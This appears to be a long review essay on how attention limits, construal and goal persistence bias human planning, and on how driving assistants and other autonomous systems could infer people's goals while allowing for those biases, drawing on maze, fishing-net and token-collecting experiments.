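# Cognitive biases in human goal pursuit and how autonomous systems should model them

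## What does it take to help someone whose choices are biased?

People pursue goals with limited attention, memory and foresight, so they often act in ways that serve their goals badly. Some of these errors are random, but others recur in the same direction, and psychologists call those cognitive biases. They matter to anyone who builds autonomous systems, meaning machines such as driving assistants and household robots that act around people without step-by-step instructions. Such a system usually has to infer what a person wants from what she does, and it can easily get this wrong if a bias shapes her actions.

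A driver who crosses an icy patch on her way to work may have seen the ice and accepted the risk because she is late, seen it but thought it less slippery than it is, or not noticed it. Her speed and path can be the same in all three cases, but a driving assistant should respond differently to each. If she accepted the risk, she learns nothing new from a warning, and taking the wheel overrides a decision that was arguably hers to make. If she misjudged the ice, she needs to know how slippery it is. If she didn't notice it, the assistant needs to point it out while she still has time to steer.

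### The icy road as a decision problem

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) built a small simulated version of this road. A car moves up a grid towards a goal square worth 100 points. It loses 1 point for each move straight ahead, 2 for each diagonal move and 10 for hitting a traffic cone. If it hits a parked car, it loses 100 points and the trip ends. Ice carries no penalty, but a car on it slips to the left or right with probability 0.4 and may hit whatever is there.

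This is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices. It consists of the situations a person can be in, the actions available to her in each, the chance that an action leads from one situation to another, and the rewards she collects. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action.

The rewards make up her *reward function*, a numerical statement of what she wants. Her *goal* is the square she is trying to reach. The reward function covers the goal and also everything she would trade against it, such as dents and lost time. A *policy* is a rule that says which action she takes in each situation: with ice ahead and the left side clear, go left. The best policy from a starting situation s is the one with the highest value

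V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for somewhat less.

Suppose a parked car stands on one side of the icy patch, and slips go left and right equally often. Crossing then carries a 0.2 chance of a crash. If the driver crashes, she loses 100 points and misses the 100 she would have earned by arriving, so crossing has an expected loss of roughly 40 points, ignoring γ. Steering round the patch loses her two or three points. A driver with these rewards and a full view of the road should go round, and the optimal drivers avoid the ice in Banerjee and colleagues' illustrative scenario.

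The same numbers show how different the three drivers are. The driver who knowingly accepts the risk would cross only if she gained nearly 40 points from the short way itself, so she must be very late. The driver who misjudges the ice must think the chance of slipping is below about 3 in 100, when it is really 40 in 100. The driver who does not notice the ice leaves it out of her planning, so straight ahead looks like the best route.

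A person's *planner* turns her reward function into a policy. It covers everything between wanting and acting, including all her biases. An ideal planner would weigh every route under the actual road conditions, but the driver's planner leaves out the ice. A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure from the choice that would best serve a person's own goal in the true situation. Because the definition uses her own goal, a driver who knowingly accepts the risk is not biased, however reckless she looks to her passenger. A driver who misses the ice may be planning perfectly well for the road she has in mind, but her choice can still be wrong for the road she is on. Missing one patch would only be an accident, so she has a bias only if she tends to overlook ice.

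### Working backwards from what people do

An assistant can observe the driver's actions but not her reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring the reward function from the actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the usual procedure as two nested loops. The inner loop computes the best policy for a candidate reward function. The outer loop compares that policy with what the person did, adjusts the candidate, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

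This works at a very large scale. In the biggest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues inferred travellers' route preferences for Google Maps from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. They found that the resulting route recommendations were 16 to 24% better by their own measure of quality.

Inverse planning is a closely related method that developed in cognitive science, partly as a theory of how people understand one another. The observer starts with a model of how a person plans and assigns probabilities to guesses about her goals, beliefs and limits. After each action, the observer raises the probability of the guesses that made it likely and lowers the rest. Because the observer infers her beliefs as well as her goals, the method can account for ignorance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*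 (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who heads toward a noodle shop that is closed. She may like noodles and not know about the closure, but a method that assumes she has full knowledge could not infer this.

An observer has to assume something about how a person's desires lead to actions. Engineers commonly assume that people act nearly optimally, with some random error, even though half a century of experiments has shown that this is false.

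Engineers and economists model people as rational mostly because the assumption generalises very well to new situations. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, argue that a theory of human decisions is useful to an engineer only if it is both accurate and generalisable. Once an observer knows what a driver values, he can compute what she ought to do on a road nobody has driven before, using the same mathematics that engineers already use to control machines. Economists generalise in the same way. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and then worked out what would happen under tax rates with little or no historical precedent.

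Another option is to train a model on records of human choices without starting from a theory. Ho and Griffiths review attempts to do this for a simple task, choosing between two gambles. In a 2015 competition, entrants had 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, and models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. When Peterson and colleagues later used choices on more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory. This approach can therefore be accurate with enough data, but all of those data were about gambles, and it is unclear what such a network would predict about a driver on ice. Ho and Griffiths expect generalisation to remain the approach's weak point.

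### Errors that do not average out

Allowing for random error covers only some kinds of human weakness. The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones by chance. This describes a driver with unsteady hands reasonably well. Over a hundred drives, she occasionally clips the ice but mostly avoids it, and an observer who looks at the whole record will correctly conclude that she prefers to stay off it.

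A driver who overlooks ice crosses it nearly every time it lies on her shortest route. An observer whose model allows only for random error will conclude that she does not mind ice, and watching a hundred more drives will make him more confident. More data helps him average out random errors, but it does not correct for a bias that his model leaves out.

Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what he values. Anyone who judged the model only by its predictions would miss this error.

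Evans and colleagues built the bias into their model of how a person plans, then inferred the person's bias and preferences together. They modelled hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to immediate rewards. Someone with this bias takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and so makes plans that she later abandons. Evans and colleagues simulated a small town with a vegetarian café and a chain of doughnut shops, and showed their model three outings by one person, two of which ended in doughnuts. A standard model infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the third outing as noise. The model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, which is only weak support for the opposite conclusion, but it had only three outings to learn from. In an experiment with 120 people who knew that the person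 had chosen the café before, most similarly interpreted a walk towards the café that ended at the doughnut shop as giving in to temptation.

The assumption of random error is just as common in the training of language models. Developers train these models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that the standard method treats all mistakes in those choices as uniform noise. But these people have the same biases as everyone else, and a model trained on their choices can learn those biases.

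### From listing biases to predicting them

If observers go wrong by leaving out biases, they need to include them, but it is hard to know which ones. Since the 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to document how people depart from the rational ideal, psychologists have reported dozens of biases and a great many heuristics, the mental shortcuts thought to produce them. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue in *Resource-rational analysis* that there are now so many proposed heuristics that it is often difficult to say which one a person will use in a new situation. An engineer may know that people are overconfident and that the first number they hear pulls their estimates towards it, but still be unable to predict whether a particular driver will see ice on the road on a given day.

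Resource rationality is an attempt to get the predictions back. The idea is that people make good use of limited attention, memory and time, so that some apparent errors are sensible economies. Ramamoorthy (2026), in a review of *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, a book by Lieder, Frederick Callaway and Griffiths, sums up the standard: a rational agent uses "the best algorithm it can afford". In the formal version, Lieder and Griffiths look for the heuristic h, among those a human brain can carry out, that maximises

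E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

where u is how good the outcome is for the person, and the cost is the time and mental effort that she can no longer spend on something else. Classical rationality is what remains when the cost is zero.

One of Lieder and Griffiths' examples is a person who faces seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, so she takes it and never looks at the other five. She may well have missed a better one, but stopping there was right if looking further would have taken enough time and effort. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, learning and childhood development have mostly solved the equation already, so people rely on habits that work well in the settings that formed them rather than solving it in their heads.

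This gives a plausible story about the ice. Banerjee and colleagues compare a driver with long experience in North Dakota, who has learned to look for ice by default, with one who drives mainly in southern California and may have learned to ignore it. In Los Angeles that habit is a good economy, since it frees attention for brake lights and merging cars. On a mountain road in January it is a bias. One would expect her to miss ice most often where it has rarely mattered to her and where traffic is already taking up her attention. An engineer can use a forecast like that, and no list of biases supplies it. (Researchers call the simplified picture of the road that she plans with a *construal*.)

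Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, tested whether limited attention and planning explain how people pursue goals. In their computer game, players managed a farm by adjusting nutrients, herbicides and pesticides over several rounds to bring it to a target state. An optimal player adjusts every input and spreads the changes evenly over the rounds. A player with limited attention should leave some inputs alone, and one who looks only a single step ahead should make large changes far from the target and small ones close to it. People were much less efficient than the optimal player, and the models with limited attention and planning predicted their choices better than the optimal model or the simpler baselines.

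That is one game, and Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They offer the approach as a method for building models, not as a finding about the mind. Their caution seems right, because a modeller who can freely choose how much mental effort a decision takes can make a lot of odd behaviour look optimal. The forecasts are therefore only as reliable as the evidence for those effort assumptions.

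### Misreading people and exploiting them

A system can fail a biased person by ignoring the bias. If an assistant watches the driver cross ice every morning and assumes she is nearly rational, it will conclude that she is happy to drive on it. It might then choose icier routes for her or drop the warnings she seems not to want. Her later behaviour may not correct the mistake, because she still doesn't notice the ice. Even if the system's designers know about biases, watching her for longer may not be enough. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that for some biases, an observer who only watches can do no better than guess.

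Systems that correctly infer what people want pose the opposite danger, because the same methods work equally well for helping people and for selling to them. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people who pay by the episode to read serial fiction online. The researchers used the text of the chapters and the readers' choices to infer what readers value, then simulated different ways of charging them. In the simulations, putting paywalls at the most gripping episodes and leaving the weaker ones free kept people reading and brought in more money.

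Lee and colleagues modelled these readers as forward-looking and rational, and a reader who pays for a good chapter may be content. But a publisher could replace the rational planner in such a model with one that gives in to temptation, as Evans and colleagues did for the doughnut shops, and search for the prices that earn the most from readers who will regret paying. Similarly, if an assistant can estimate what the driver overlooks well enough to point out the ice, a toll company could use the same estimate to print its surcharge where she will not look.

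## How does limited attention shape the plans people make?

Anyone who wants to warn a driver about ice, or hide a surcharge from her, first has to predict what she will overlook when she plans her route. Most models of planning are little help with this, because they assume that people take in the whole problem and save effort only in how they search it. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes decision-tree search as the main framework in the field. In this kind of search, the planner considers some actions, then some of the actions that could follow each of them, and stops after a few steps. A chess player who plans like this knows where every piece stands but thinks only three moves ahead. She could also save effort by considering one corner of the board and ignoring the pieces elsewhere.

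*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021; published in *Nature* in 2022) presents value-guided construal, a theory of how people simplify the problem itself.

### Planning as if part of the world were missing

The theory describes a person's task as a set of elements, each with an effect on her. For example, she stops if she walks into a couch, and she may slip if she drives onto ice. She selects some of these elements, which make up her construal, and works out the best plan for a world that contains only them. She then carries out the plan in the full world, where the elements she left out still have their effects. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to move a coffee table and thinks about the table but not about the couch behind her. Her plan would work if the couch weren't there, but she backs into it when she moves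 the table.

So the worth of a construal depends on what happens when she acts on it. Ho and colleagues define the value of representation of a construal c as

VOR(c) = U(plan made with c) − C(c)

where U is the utility she can expect from carrying out the plan in the real world, and C is the number of elements in the construal. Her goal and her other wants stay the same whichever construal she picks. Only her idea of what will happen to her gets simpler.

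In a hypothetical example, a driver is following a slow car and wants to overtake. A second car is coming up in the passing lane, and a third is parked on the verge, well clear of both lanes. If she attends only to the slow car, she pulls out in front of the second car, for an expected utility of −20. If she also attends to the second car, she waits for a gap, and her expected utility is 50. Attending to the parked car as well doesn't change her plan, so her expected utility stays at 50. Each car she attends to subtracts 1 from these utilities.

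| Cars in the construal | Utility of the plan | Cost | Value of representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | −20 | 1 | −21 |
| Car ahead, car in passing lane | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Car ahead, car in passing lane, parked car | 50 | 3 | 47 |

The best construal leaves out the parked car, even if it is bright red and closer to her than either of the others, because attending to it would not improve her plan. If the car stood where she needed to pull back in, attending to it would be well worth a point.

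In Ho and colleagues' model, people can choose a construal that isn't the best one. The probability of choosing c is proportional to exp(VOR(c)/α), where a higher α makes the choice more random. For the predictions they registered in advance, they set α to 0.1. At that setting, the driver is about 22,000 times as likely to plan with two cars as with three, because the VOR of planning with two is one point higher. The predicted probability that she notices a particular car is the sum of the probabilities of all the construals that contain it.

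The driver on the icy road looks like a problem for this theory. Crossing the ice loses her far more points on average than steering around it, so an ideal planner would include the patch in her construal despite losing 1 point for attending to it. If real drivers overlook ice, either something besides this trade-off must determine what their construals include, or the theory does not describe people.

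### The maze experiments

Ho and colleagues tested their model by having people solve mazes on a screen. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with a black cross in the middle, seven blue obstacles and a goal, and participants used the arrow keys to move a dot to the goal. Everything was visible, so a participant who failed to register an obstacle had ignored it. The model subtracted 1 point for each step and 1 point for each obstacle in the construal, the simplified version of the maze used for planning. An obstacle was therefore worth attending to only if ignoring it would lose more than 1 point. Seven obstacles allow 128 construals, and Ho and colleagues computed the best plan for each and how that plan would turn out in the real maze.

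In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes. After each maze, Ho and colleagues highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked people to rate, on an eight-point scale, "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" People tended to report high awareness of the obstacles that the model marked as worth including and low awareness of the others. In the next experiment, the obstacles disappeared after the first step, so people had to plan the whole route beforehand, and the results showed the same pattern.

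These answers depend on how well people can recall what they were aware of, and people might also remember an obstacle just because the dot passed it. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four *critical mazes*, in which some important obstacles lay far from the best path. For example, an obstacle that blocks the left side of a maze is the reason to go right, even though people who go right never come near it. The researchers also gave half of the participants a stricter memory test, in which they saw two obstacles, had to pick the one that had been in the maze, and rated their confidence. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

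In two further experiments, obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them. Participants uncovered obstacles more often, and looked at them for longer, if the model marked them as relevant. Together these planning experiments had 825 participants.

Another 660 people served as controls and did no planning. Some looked at the same patterns while waiting for a red dot to appear, for the same length of time that an earlier participant had spent planning. Others collected "breadcrumbs" laid along an earlier participant's route. Both groups then answered the same questions about the obstacles. Their answers accounted for some of what the planners remembered, but the model still helped predict the rest.

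Ho and colleagues also compared value-guided construal with ten rival predictors. Some came from search models, in which a person notices an obstacle because she runs into it while trying out routes in her head. Others measured how far the obstacle was from the start, the goal, the walls or the path. Value-guided construal improved on the rivals' predictions for every measure. In the first experiment, though, an obstacle's distance from the path mattered more. Dropping it from the statistical model worsened the fit about twice as much as dropping value-guided construal did. Value-guided construal was the most important predictor only in the critical mazes and the mouse experiments.

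These results are good evidence that people notice things partly because those things matter to their plans. Ho and colleagues also conclude that people "optimally balance the complexity of a task representation and its utility". The results support this stronger claim less well, because someone could notice useful obstacles more often than useless ones and still have a selection that is far from the best possible.

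### Finding a good construal without trying them all

It is also unclear how anyone could choose the best construal. To score one, a person has to know how its plan would turn out in the full world, which means thinking about everything in it. The driver, for example, would have to think about the ice to decide whether to include it in the construal. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that finding the best simplification this way takes more work than not simplifying at all.

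Ho and colleagues state that their procedure of trying all 128 construals does not describe what happens in people's heads, and they leave the real process to later research. TheScienceBreaker's *How do people see, simplify, and solve problems?*, a popular summary of their study, suggests that one could start with the simplest construal and add details as needed.

Chen and colleagues built a model along those lines. It starts with an almost empty maze, plans a route, and follows that route in simulation one step at a time. Before each step, it checks whether the real maze has an obstacle in the next square and, if so, adds the obstacle to its construal and plans again from there. It also gradually forgets obstacles that have not come up for a while. In the overtaking example, the driver would imagine pulling out, check the passing lane, see the car there and only then take it into account,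 without ever comparing one construal with another.

When Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data from the maze experiments, their just-in-time model and value-guided construal predicted memory for obstacles in the recall test almost equally well. In the two mouse experiments, the just-in-time model's predictions correlated more strongly with how often people uncovered each obstacle (0.88 against 0.65 for value-guided construal in one, and 0.95 against 0.74 in the other). The just-in-time model also held fewer obstacles in memory on average across 40 randomly generated mazes.

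Chen and colleagues used a different task to test the two theories against each other. Participants saw a ball above an array of obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. Some obstacles were placed where the ball would hit them but land in the same bucket anyway. Others were placed where the ball would hit them only about half the time, but with a large effect on where it landed. Under value-guided construal, people should remember the obstacles that affect the result and ignore the ones that don't, but participants did the reverse. Their memory correlated at −0.65 with the predictions of value-guided construal and at 0.84 with those of the just-in-time model, whose settings were kept from an earlier experiment.

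That result is strong evidence against value-guided construal as an account of what people do moment by moment. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that people plan with a small, useful part of the world, since the just-in-time model plans that way too. The just-in-time model still doesn't explain why the driver misses the ice, because the patch lies on the driver's imagined route and a check of the road ahead ought to find it. But the simulated planner only has to detect a wall in the next square, whereas the driver has to recognise that a dark, shiny bit of road is dangerous. Chen and colleagues expect that in familiar surroundings people combine this sort of checking with what they have learned before, and the driver may have learned the wrong thing.

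### Why people keep an old construal

Reusing a construal that has worked before saves a person from building a new one, but it can also stop her from seeing something obvious. In the 1940s the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a box of tacks and a book of matches, and told them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people tried to melt the candle onto the wall or tack it there directly, and never thought of using the box. Psychologists call it *functional fixedness* when a person who knows an object in one role overlooks another role it could play.

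In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Mark Ho points out that people who failed to solve the candle problem were thinking hard, and that they accepted the answer at once when they heard it. They knew that a box can hold up a candle, but they pictured the box in the problem only as a container.

*Rational simplification and rigidity in human planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) explains this by two kinds of effort: representing details, as in the original theory, and switching from one way of representing a task to another. Ho compares the effort of switching to that of changing between languages. The earlier maze study had a mild version of this idea, since a person could revise her construal as she planned, but each element she added took effort. The newer theory concerns a change in the *kind* of detail she considers. A pedestrian normally treats a building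 as one large obstacle. To see it as a set of corridors she could walk through, she has to start thinking about doors and hallways, which would be a waste of effort on most walks.

To test this, Ho, Cohen and Griffiths ran two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, using mazes made of notched blocks. In the early mazes the notches were useless, so participants could do well by treating each block as solid. In later mazes the notches offered shortcuts. Participants ignored the notches in the early mazes, and many kept ignoring them when a notch would have given them a better route. A model with both costs accounted for participants' good choices, bad choices and response times.

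Sticking with the old picture can be reasonable. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* argues that, for strategies in general, the time a person spends finding and learning a better one can easily outweigh what she gains from it, especially in the short run. A participant who has just solved several mazes without using a notch has little reason to keep checking the notches.

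This goes some way towards explaining the driver who is used to southern California. The road surface is to her what the notches were to the people in the mazes: it was always there and it never mattered, and nothing tells her that this has changed until she slips. (A person can also stop noticing alternatives because she has committed herself to a goal, which is a different cause of rigidity.)

The comparison is loose because a driver who overlooks ice may crash, while a participant who overlooks a notch only walks a few extra squares. People would presumably make more effort to switch when the stakes are high, but only if they know it.

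### Attention spills over to neighbours

Both costs concern how much a person represents and how often she changes it. Neither depends on where things are, but location also matters, as it does when searching for a friend in a crowd. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2025), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, studied the role of location with the same kind of maze. They reanalysed the first two of Ho and colleagues' experiments and ran a new one in the laboratory, in which 35 people had six seconds to study each maze with their eyes fixed on the centre while a camera tracked their gaze.

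Participants who were aware of an obstacle were more likely to be aware of the ones next to it and less likely to be aware of the ones furthest away, whether or not those obstacles mattered to their route. Value-guided construal does not predict this, because an obstacle that doesn't matter to the route should be left out of the construal even if it is next to one that does.

People's awareness also came closer to the best construal when the obstacles that mattered were mostly on the left or right side of the maze. They solved these mazes faster and strayed less from the shortest path. When the important obstacles lay on both sides, people found it harder to pick them out. Dividing the mazes into top and bottom halves gave no consistent result.

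Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues then changed the model to allow for a "spotlight" of attention by averaging the original prediction for each obstacle with the predictions for any others within three squares. The new version fitted people's reports better in all three datasets. In the new experiment, the improvement came entirely from mazes with important obstacles on both sides, which makes sense if those are the mazes where people have trouble attending to only the obstacles they need.

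People differed a good deal. Some showed almost no spillover, and some attended mainly to one side of the screen, even in mazes where both sides mattered equally. The tendency was very stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between the one-sided mazes and the rest. It is close to what researchers in this field call an *attentional bias*, a standing tendency to notice or ignore certain kinds of things regardless of how much they matter to the task.

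How attention moves is less certain. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the spotlight model is too simple, and that people may trace a route through the maze, with attention spreading along it. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied that tracing alone can't explain why their participants often registered obstacles far from the route. They accept that people may use both a spotlight and tracing.

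### Are people's construals optimal?

People's choices about what to attend to might still be optimal if the formula measured effort differently. It assumes that every element takes the same effort to attend to. But if attention spreads, a second obstacle right beside the first takes almost no extra effort, while one on the far side of the screen takes a lot. If the formula accounted for distance, some of the apparent errors would become sensible ways to save effort. This may well be right, but modellers who are free to choose how effort is measured can make many kinds of behaviour look optimal. Accounting for distance also doesn't easily explain some of the findings. In three of the new mazes, people on average concentrated on the wrong side, away from the obstacles that mattered, and it is hard to see what effort this saved.

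More traditional planning research has run into similar limits. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022), Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues computed the best way to search a decision tree when every mental step takes effort. People adapted their search to the task much as the optimal model predicted, but they also departed from the model systematically. Callaway and colleagues suspect there are further mental limits that nobody has identified yet.

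We can't tell from these mazes how much these departures matter. In the new experiment, people solved 95% of the mazes within 20 seconds and close to the shortest path, so a poor construal rarely did any harm. People were even faster on trials where their awareness matched the ideal construal less well. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that other influences, such as the layout, affect both awareness and speed. An imperfect construal may also be good enough for a small, static maze. Mistakes matter more on a road with moving traffic, but nobody has yet shown that the spillover effect occurs there.

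If paying attention to one object makes people more likely to notice things near it, a driver should be more likely to notice ice beside a parked car she is already watching than the same ice on an empty stretch of lane. A formula that predicts what people notice only from whether it is worth noticing gives no reason to expect a difference, provided the ice is equally dangerous in both places. An assistant that relied on this formula alone would assume she had seen the ice in both cases.

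For a system that models people, value-guided construal is therefore more useful as a baseline than as a complete description. It gives the construal that would serve a person best under a stated trade-off between the quality of her plan and the attention it requires, but her habits and the layout of the scene lead her to depart from it. Banerjee and colleagues use it as a baseline by adding a bias towards noticing or ignoring particular kinds of object, which they try to estimate from how a person drives.

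## Why do people keep pursuing a goal when a better one appears?

Halfway to work, the driver from the icy road hears that her morning meeting has moved online. She could join it from a café she is about to pass, but she drives on to the office. She may just find it hard to drop a goal once she has chosen it, though a passenger would probably conclude that she badly wants to be at the office.

Psychologists use *goal commitment*, or goal persistence, to mean the tendency to keep pursuing a chosen goal more than its present value warrants. Chu and Schulz (2022), in *Because I want to*, collect examples from earlier research. Investors put more money into projects that are clearly failing, experienced pilots stay on course despite plain signs of danger, and doctors keep patients on a treatment when better ones exist.

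### The fishing-net game

In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) measured goal commitment with a game about filling fishing nets. On each turn, the player sees how much crab, octopus and fish is on offer and adds one of the three to her net. A net can hold only one kind of seafood, so if she switches from crab to octopus, she loses all her crab. She earns £0.25 for a full net and nothing for a partly filled one. The offers drift a little from turn to turn, and each has a 10% chance of jumping up and a 10% chance of dropping sharply.

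Suppose a player has 25 crab in a net that holds 40 when the crab offer drops to 2 per turn and the octopus offer rises to 10. If the offers stay there, she needs eight more turns to fill the net with crab, but only four if she starts again with octopus. Turns are limited, so she should throw the crab away.

Holton and colleagues compared four models of how people decide. The simplest chooses the largest offer on the screen. The second chooses the option that would leave the most in the net after this turn, so it stays with 27 crab rather than switching to 10 octopus. The third calculates how many turns each option would need if the offers never changed. The most complex, the *tree-search model*, simulates many possible futures using the game's true rules and chooses the option that fills the net soonest on average. It comes close to the best possible play, and it predicted the 30 players'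 choices better than the other three.

Even so, the players stayed with their catch longer than the tree-search model recommends. To measure this, Holton and colleagues fitted a curve to each player's choices:

P(abandon) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁v))

Here v is the advantage of switching according to the tree-search model, roughly the number of turns it would save. β₁ is how strongly the player responds to that advantage, and β₀ is her general leaning towards switching. Her persistence bias is −β₀/β₁, the value of v at which she is equally likely to stay or switch. It would be zero for a player with no bias, who would favour switching as soon as it saved any time, but it was above zero for every player. The players were also more reluctant to switch the fuller their nets were, beyond what the model justifies.

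A player may switch because her current catch becomes scarce, which Holton and colleagues call frustration, or because another becomes plentiful, which they call temptation. As the net filled, both had less influence on players' choices, but the influence of temptation fell faster. Players with a nearly full net of crab still responded to a sharp drop in crab, but they responded less to a comparable increase in octopus.

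Holton and colleagues suspected that players were paying less attention to the alternatives, and tested this with a separate task in a later session. Before each turn, the three seafood symbols appeared for half a second in random places, and players clicked where they remembered seeing each one. Although players knew their accuracy would not affect the offers, they were faster and more accurate for the symbol of whatever they were collecting. The longer they had been collecting it, the more accurately they placed its symbol, while their accuracy for the other two stayed the same. Players with a larger advantage for their own symbol also had stronger persistence biases, with a correlation of 0.50. Choosing a goal seems to narrow the construal people plan with.

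### What 30 players and five patients can show

Each player made about 400 choices, so the game measures individuals fairly well, and 30 players are enough to show that over-persistence is common among people like them, mostly young adults recruited through Oxford mailing lists and social media. The correlation with attention is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.73, so attention could account for anything from about 3% to about half of the variation between players. The correlation also doesn't show whether narrow attention makes people persist or determined people pay closer attention to their goal.

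While players were in a brain scanner, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain, tracked their progress even between decisions, and more strongly in players with larger persistence biases. Brain damage can give better evidence about causes than scans can. Holton and colleagues then recruited 26 patients with lesions in various places, 23 of whom completed the game. They searched the whole brain for places where damage was associated with less persistence and found only one, in the same area.

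The five patients with damage there filled their nets faster than the other patients did and about as fast as healthy people of the same age. Their choices were no more random than anyone else's, so they seem to have given up on nets at better moments.

Two separate methods identified the same area, which is good reason to think it contributes to commitment. But with only five patients, one or two unusual people could change the result a lot. The damaged region that the search found was also barely large enough to count, at 269 units of brain volume against a threshold of 255. The study gives little idea of the effect's size, and using a number from it in a model of healthy people would be a mistake.

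### People persist even when they have nothing to lose

In the fishing game, a player who switches loses everything in her net, so the loss itself may be what stops her. Economists use the term *sunk cost* for money, time or effort that a person has already spent and can't get back. It shouldn't affect her next choice, because it is gone whatever she does, but people often carry on so as not to have wasted it. (The crab in the net does matter to the next choice, because it leaves less to collect. The tree-search model already allows for this, and players over-persisted even so.)

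*Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) describes a card game in which players collect sets of seven cat, hat or car tokens and lose none of them when they switch from one set to another. In some blocks of 30 rounds, one kind of token turns up 80% of the time when a player tries for it, and the other two only 20% of the time. In the next block, a different kind is easier to get. Players know that the odds change between blocks, but they have to find out which kind is now easier.

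Say a player has five cats and one hat when hats become easy to get. She needs either two more cats, which will take ten rounds on average, or six more hats, which will take seven and a half. She should collect hats first, and she will keep her cats while she does. In conflicts like this, players chose the set with the most progress more often than the one that was best according to a forward-looking model. They also tended to return to the set with the most progress after switching away. When Aenugu and O'Doherty told players at the start of each block how uneven the odds were, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

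Aenugu and O’Doherty propose that people judge a goal by its *momentum*:

momentum = fraction completed × current rate of progress

In the example, cats have a momentum of 5/7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and hats 1/7 × 0.8 = 0.11, so the player sticks with cats. In the full model she also has to learn the rates from experience, so just after the odds change she still expects cats to come nearly as fast as before. This favours cats even more.

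The momentum model predicted choices better than its rivals in all four experiments, which had between 39 and 67 players each. One experiment used sets of four, six and eight tokens to separate the fraction completed from the number of tokens still missing, and the momentum model, which uses the fraction, again did best. But among players who knew how uneven the odds were, 42% were better described by a simpler rule of finding the easiest token and sticking with it until the block ended. Those players also completed more sets.

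People can become committed to a goal before they have made any progress toward it. Chu and Schulz told 56 adults four short stories, each about two characters in equal trouble, such as a family of hungry kittens and a family of lost ones. Helping one required a short, dull task, such as clicking 5 times, and helping the other required a longer version, such as clicking 20 times. Adults who saw the tasks before choosing whom to help took the longer one in 1.14 of the four stories on average. Others chose first, then learned that their choice came with the longer task and that they could switch. They kept the longer task in 2.89 stories on average. Children aged four to six, who copied simple or complicated drawings, gave almost the same results (1.14 and 2.81).

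Both adults and children were more willing to switch when Chu and Schulz told them that the kittens they had picked had already been helped. This suggests that those who had kept their first choice were not just refusing to change their answer. Chu and Schulz think that a goal is rewarding as soon as people adopt it, because it guides what they do and think about next.

Ordinary preferences could explain much of the gap, though. Someone who likes lost kittens enough to click 15 extra times will take the harder task in either group. The harder task belonged to her favourite only half the time in the first group but always in the second, so preferences alone could double the figure from 1.14 to about 2.3. That leaves a difference of little more than half a story out of four as evidence of commitment, and Chu and Schulz call the study preliminary.

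### The effort of changing goals

Switching goals takes mental effort, even when the person loses nothing by it. *Investigating the Role of Representation Switching Costs in Goal Persistence Bias* (Molinaro, Lidayan and Collins, 2025) examines whether this effort is why people stick to their goals. A new goal can require a new way of seeing the task. In the study's game, the goals came in pairs, and both goals in a pair used the same rule for choosing actions. The 67 participants in the first experiment persisted too long, and when they did switch, they preferred a goal with the same rule. Those with the strongest preference also slowed down most after a change of rule.

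That shows which goals people switch to, but it is weaker evidence about why they stay. Molinaro and colleagues plan to test whether people persist longer when the alternatives follow a different rule.

Changing goals can take effort even within a single task. In the four studies of *Control adjustment costs limit goal flexibility* (*Psychological Review*, 2026), people did one demanding task under changing goals, such as speed or accuracy. After a change, they did not fully reach the level of attention or caution that the new goal required. They fell further short when the two goals required very different levels, when they had less time to adjust and when the goals changed often. Ileri Tayar and colleagues (2026) found that people also try to avoid shifting between mental states, such as relaxed and intense focus, when they have the choice, which worse performance after a switch would not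 show by itself.

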